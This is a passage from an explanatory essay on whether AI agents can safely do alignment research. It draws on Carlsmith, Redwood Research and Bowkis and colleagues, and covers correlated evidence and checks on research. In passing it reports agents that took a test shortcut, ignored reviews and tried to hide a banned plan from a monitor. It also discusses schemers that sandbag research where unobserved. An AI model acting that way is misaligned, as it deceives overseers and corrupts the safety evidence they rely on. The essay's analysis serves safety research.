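Most of the faults that non-experts could have found were in how the agents had worked. Repeating an experiment from scratch would expose a lucky score, and testing methods on new data would expose many that depend on quirks of the old data. An evaluator can pay somebody to run either check and compare the numbers herself. The records of the work showed abandoned aims, ignored reviews and, in some cases, an agent's stated plan to deceive a monitor. They were too long for a person to read in full, but an AI system could search them and quote the relevant passages.

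Reading the code takes more skill. Once somebody pointed it out, a programmer could confirm that an agent had sorted solutions by the model that wrote them. Recognising this as a shortcut rather than a clever method requires understanding the experiment's purpose. The researchers who designed the experiment had not foreseen this shortcut.

It took experts to find that a proof contained a sign error, that a theorem wasn't the one the prize asked for, that Erdős's problems already had solutions, and that an agent had chosen the wrong data for its question. Apart from the sign error, these faults concern the choice of question and whether the work answered it. Rerunning the work would reproduce all of them. In the manager's case, repeating the analysis could reveal an arithmetic mistake or a convenient choice of samples, but it would again include the four studies with the wrong solvent.

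Whether an evaluator can find even the easier faults depends on what the developer gives her. Chen and colleagues could search every attempt their agents made. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. It did not release the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Sutherland thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

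## Where does the approach break down?

Rerunning an analysis or reading an agent's records can reveal that a good score was luck or that the agent abandoned an aim. Clymer meant his proposal for questions that such checks don't settle. It is weakest when only argument can settle a question, when a conclusion rests on many studies that share an assumption, when nobody can safely correct a mistake afterwards, and when the assistant has aims of its own.

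### Questions that only argument can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people check it. In the first, success means improving a measured number, such as a model's error rate when it predicts text. In the second, ordinary empirical science, scientists have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, and their disagreements can last for generations.

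In alignment research, developers can measure how often a model cheats on a test and run experiments to find out why. But no experiment available today can settle whether an overall strategy for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is sound.

Here, "conceptual" refers to how research is checked, not the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

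He proposes automating the empirical part first. AI systems that matched top human experts at experimental work could run many experiments on the tools evaluators need, such as debate, ways of reading a model's internal activity, and methods for predicting how trained behaviour carries over to new tasks. Better tools would help people judge conceptual work by AI systems. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build expert-level AI researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Developers would still have to combine many kinds of evidence to assess the risk, which he considers partly a conceptual task.

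This plan sensibly postpones the hardest grading until evaluators are better equipped. Its weak point is the step from testing the tools to relying on them for conceptual questions. Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments on oversight are harder to run in subjects like philosophy, where there are no agreed answers to score against. To some extent, researchers would have to test the tools on other subjects and hope the lessons carry over.

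Wentworth, who compared the developer to a client hiring an expert, objects that ordinary science already depends heavily on conceptual judgement. He wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals after releasing them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as he could tell, the first figure came from measuring how quickly a chemical cleared from the gap between two cells and assuming that reabsorption had cleared it. He thinks most of the chemical drifts away instead. Repeating the experiments would produce the same two numbers, so someone who trusted only experiments would probably conclude that the answer depends on the method.

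The water manager's report could contain the same kind of mistake. Suppose a laboratory seals pieces of the lining in jars of water and finds that the concentration of the harmful compound stops rising after eight weeks. The report concludes that leaching stops, but the water in the jars may have absorbed as much of the compound as it can, in which case fresh water flowing through a pipe would keep drawing it out. Ten more laboratories could repeat the test and get the same result without revealing the mistake.

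Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests such an error, researchers can usually test for it. In the manager's case, they could change the water every day. He also argued that AI companies will need systems with this kind of judgement for biology and for their own research, so they have a commercial reason to develop it. Wentworth largely agreed about the incentive, but pointed out that a developer who asks whether a paper is missing a key idea can usually verify one that the assistant names, but can't verify that nothing is missing if it says the paper looks good.

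Wentworth's point is serious because an evaluator about to rely on a report mostly needs to know that nothing important is missing. Another participant in the discussion suggested requiring only that the assistant not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. A developer could test this on old papers whose hidden assumptions have since come to light, by comparing how many the assistant and human reviewers each find. This would be useful, but it would cover only assumptions that somebody eventually noticed. Starting with empirical research still seems right, as long as developers don't assume that an experiment has been checked because somebody has repeated it.

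### When the experts disagree

An evaluator who can't judge conceptual research herself can't simply hire an expert, because experts often disagree about it. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good, so it is unclear whose opinion should define "expert level". Critics of handing research to AI systems argue that if well-informed people reach opposite conclusions, good judgement in this field must be very hard to achieve.

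Redwood Research mostly rejects this objection, arguing that human researchers would have the same disagreements if they did the work themselves. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer humans to AI systems, and could only favour plans that don't rely on today's researchers, such as raising human intelligence. Redwood names four well-known people in the field who disagree a great deal, including Rohin Shah and Nate Soares, and guesses that an AI system with judgement like any of theirs would be good enough. Errors on difficult questions might make the work about five times slower, and Redwood grants that the absolute risk could still be high.

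Redwood Research adds that developers could combine several approaches to reasoning. Suppose four experts put the chance that a safety method will work at 90%, 70%, 30% and 5%. Their average is 49%, which gets a Brier score of 0.26 if the method works and 0.24 if it fails. An expert picked at random would do worse on average, scoring 0.37 if it works and 0.35 if it fails. The average forecast never scores worse than the experts do on average, and its advantage grows as their forecasts spread out.

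A forecast of 49% is no more useful than a coin toss to someone deciding whether to rely on the method. Combining opinions protects against picking the wrong expert, but it doesn't show which expert is right, and it can't correct a mistake they all make.

Developers could learn more by testing the approaches against each other. They could give AI systems different habits of reasoning, restrict what each system knows, and see which habits would have predicted past events best. Nobody can do this properly with human experts, because they can't forget what happened. Redwood Research warns that it may be hard to find test questions that resemble the ones that matter.

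The comparison with human researchers answers the objection about disagreement, but it doesn't show that AI research would be as reliable as human research, because AI systems might make mistakes that are harder to find.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that they will. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does alignment research on the next. People and agents turn the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. The paper defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the next generation, which then helps assess the one after it.

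The argument assumes that the first agents are not scheming. It then goes as follows:

1. Developers can't safely measure the thing they care about, which is how a powerful system would behave when it could do serious harm. They have to measure substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests.
2. Somebody must judge what the substitutes imply and combine many results into one estimate. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks.
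3. People will therefore make errors that nobody notices, and so will agents trained on people's ratings.
4. These errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Developers may therefore deploy a dangerous system while believing that they have good evidence of its safety.

One reason for the fourth step is that training on approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Apart from the effect of training on approval, these are mostly predictions, and unfamiliar mistakes may become less of a problem as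 reviewers learn to recognise them.

The paper's most distinctive point, made in the second step, is that an assessment can be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose ten studies test whether a system is safe, and each has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is unsafe. One favourable result then triples the odds that the system is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

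Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that every study then has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result whether or not the system is safe. For n favourable results, the odds are multiplied by

0.9ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ)

The table shows the odds that the system is safe, for someone who began at even odds.

| Favourable studies | If the studies are independent | With a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
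| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The chance that the system is unsafe is about 9%, not one in 59,000. The shared assumption causes a very large error only when someone combines the studies. For a single study, it only lowers the odds from 3 to 2.5, so a reviewer who examined the studies one at a time would have little reason to object to any of them.

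More studies of the same kind can't raise the odds above 10 to 1, but research on the assumption itself could. If it reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the limit would rise to 100 to 1. Researchers can only do this for an assumption they have noticed, and nobody can calculate the chance that an unnoticed one is false.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. The agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, and the human reviewers may share biases. Some links between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others can appear suddenly. For example, if the next system gains an ability that many papers assumed it lacked, their conclusions all fail together.

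Developers could simplify the links by basing the assessment on a few key papers, but they would then depend on an agent's judgement about which papers matter. Debate doesn't yet solve the problem either. It breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows.

The paper suggests borrowing from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed using diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. It also suggests having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which reviewers could read in full. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if all the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones would score well by repeating it.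 In that case, they would help only if reviewers were more likely to notice the assumption in a few studies than in hundreds.

### Replies to the argument

One of several people who responded online after the paper appeared in May 2026 thought it overstates the risk of overconfidence. This reader argued that people will know AI research contains slop, even if they can't tell where, and will give it less weight. In that case, millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would be lost productivity, though some people would still accept bad evidence that confirmed their views.

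General distrust of AI research would protect people if they discounted the whole body of evidence, but discounting each paper separately isn't enough. Suppose an assessor treats each favourable result as multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. Ten results still give odds of about 58 to 1, and twenty give about 3,300 to 1, even though the papers share an assumption that limits the odds to 10 to 1. Distrust therefore protects people less as the number of papers grows, unless they also ask what the papers have in common.

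An engineer who verifies physical AI systems replied that people can supervise more of the work than the paper implies. In his field, engineers list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have missed. Once they find a failure, they can usually turn it into a routine check. With this approach, people could partly measure whether they had tested enough. He conceded that it doesn't help with combining correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

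Another reader compared the problem to how banks priced bundles of mortgages before 2008. Their models used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together. Each calculation looked sound, but they all failed when prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because the people doing the calculations had no incentive to question the assumptions behind them. An assistant that good graders had trained to seek the truth might question such assumptions, but only if that habit carried over to assumptions its graders also held.

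A developer who has been building software for supervising research agents gave a more practical reply. The software shows the assumptions and datasets that different pieces of work share, so that a flaw in one dataset casts doubt on everything that used it. The developer hasn't yet found a version they prefer to their usual way of working, but a non-expert could still use such a list. The manager could ask which of her report's eleven studies used sealed jars. If all eleven did, she would know that they don't provide eleven separate reasons to believe that leaching stops.

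### No safe second try

Science has often recovered from errors that whole fields shared, such as belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to researchers repeatedly building on an idea, finding that it fails and revising it. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, and less well in psychology. It also takes time, and the early failures have to be survivable.

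Most decisions based on research allow some correction. The water manager could fit the lining on one street and monitor the water for five years before buying more. If the report is wrong, she would only have to replace a few hundred metres of pipe. A developer can also begin with a limited deployment, but that is less informative because an AI system may behave differently when it has much more power.

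*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it in a dish is safe, but the result may not apply to patients. Capabilities researchers can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback, because good ideas eventually improve a test score or a company's profits, while bad ones mostly waste money. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

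The note claims only that the feedback itself is not what makes increasing AI capabilities dangerous, not that increasing them is safe. The crucial question, according to the note, is whether alignment research has tasks with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If it doesn't, automated capabilities work could outpace automated alignment work, even if the alignment problem has a solution.

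Developers could reduce the danger by moving in small steps, so that each generation of agents only has to assess a slightly more capable one, but this requires more assessments. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over ten generations is 18%. Redwood Research hopes that a good enough first system would improve its own alignment and build better-aligned successors, which could make later errors less likely. But that depends on getting the early assessments right, because a dangerous system might not try to make its successors safer.

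### Tests still need an argument

According to an argument known as automation collapse, developers would save less human work than it appears by testing the methods AI systems invent instead of judging the systems' reasoning.

The argument concerns three ways to produce a safety method. In the first, people write the method and argue that it works. In the second, AI systems write it and people test the results. In the third, AI systems write it and people check the systems' reasoning, including their reasons for trusting any new kind of test. A test result is evidence of safety only if there is a good argument that passing the test implies safety. So although the second way looks easier than the third because nobody has to follow an AI system's argument, people still have to make an argument of their own, and it needs the same scrutiny as the argument in the first way.

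Suppose the assistant invents a new lining, and the manager wants evidence that it will last twenty years. A laboratory keeps samples in hot water for six months to speed up ageing, and the lining passes. This is good evidence only if heat speeds up the same chemical changes that time would cause. If cold water slowly makes the lining brittle in a way that hot water doesn't, the test will miss it. Even though the assistant invented the lining and the laboratory tested it, somebody still has to understand the chemistry well enough to rule this out.

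The collapse need not be bad. Once chemists have established that the hot-water test is sound, the assistant can try a thousand linings and the manager can rely on the results, because the human argument is about the test rather than each lining. The hidden tests that Chen and colleagues used also relied on a human argument that agents can't tailor a method to a test they never see. But people would need a separate argument to show that a small model's score on a deception test predicts how a much more powerful system would behave.

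The reasoning also suggests using less automation where possible. If people understand a test well enough to trust it with a complicated AI-run search, they may be able to design a simpler procedure that relies on the same facts and is easier to analyse. Such a procedure may not exist in a given case, but it seems worth looking for one.

Otherwise, people have to check the AI systems' reasoning directly. An assistant that reports its doubts honestly would make this easier. But developers would have to decide in advance what evidence they will accept and who will judge it, because they may be tempted to lower the standard once they see an impressive argument.

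### An assistant with aims of its own

Clymer's proposal assumes that the assistant is not egregiously misaligned, and he accepts that the proposal fails if it is. A system with hidden aims could deliberately do poor research wherever it predicted that nobody would notice. Its good grades for reasoning would then show only that it can produce what graders like.

Carlsmith points out that people normally judge research by both the work and the process behind it. They trust a colleague's result partly because they have checked it and partly because they know she is trying to do good research. If an AI system might be scheming, evidence about its process loses much of its value, so evaluators have to rely more on checking the work itself. Training for truth-seeking instead requires them to put more weight on the process.

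The other failures can occur without scheming, and they are often a matter of degree. An assistant that misses one shared assumption in three is still useful to someone who knows this. But a scheming assistant's good record on questions people can check doesn't show how it will behave on questions they can't.

It is uncertain how likely such a system is. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also found it plausible that the first systems able to do expert-level alignment research would not be schemers by default, at least if they arrived soon and resembled those models. AI systems have changed a good deal since then. A few of the agents that Chen and colleagues studied tried to hide a banned plan from a monitor. Under Bowkis and colleagues' definition, isolated misconduct like this is not scheming, because it doesn't show that the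 agents had a lasting hidden objective, but it is not reassuring about how agents with such an objective would behave.

Carlsmith considers three ways to continue despite the risk. Developers could use systems that work only towards short-term goals, and so have less reason to scheme. They could look for scheming and train it away, which would need methods other than grading how reasonable a report looks. Or they could accept research from systems they don't trust, but only where people can check the results very thoroughly. He says this last option should scare people, and that developers should first look for a different plan and treat this one as a temporary measure at most. He is more hopeful about getting empirical research from such systems than conceptual research.

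Redwood Research recommends deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because it expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme. Developers could also hand over some tasks while people keep others, such as strategic decisions, for a while. But Redwood doubts that precautions designed for an untrustworthy system could ever support full deference. Under full deference, AI systems would also decide how to handle the risks from AI as a whole, and people could not check those decisions well enough to catch a system working against them.
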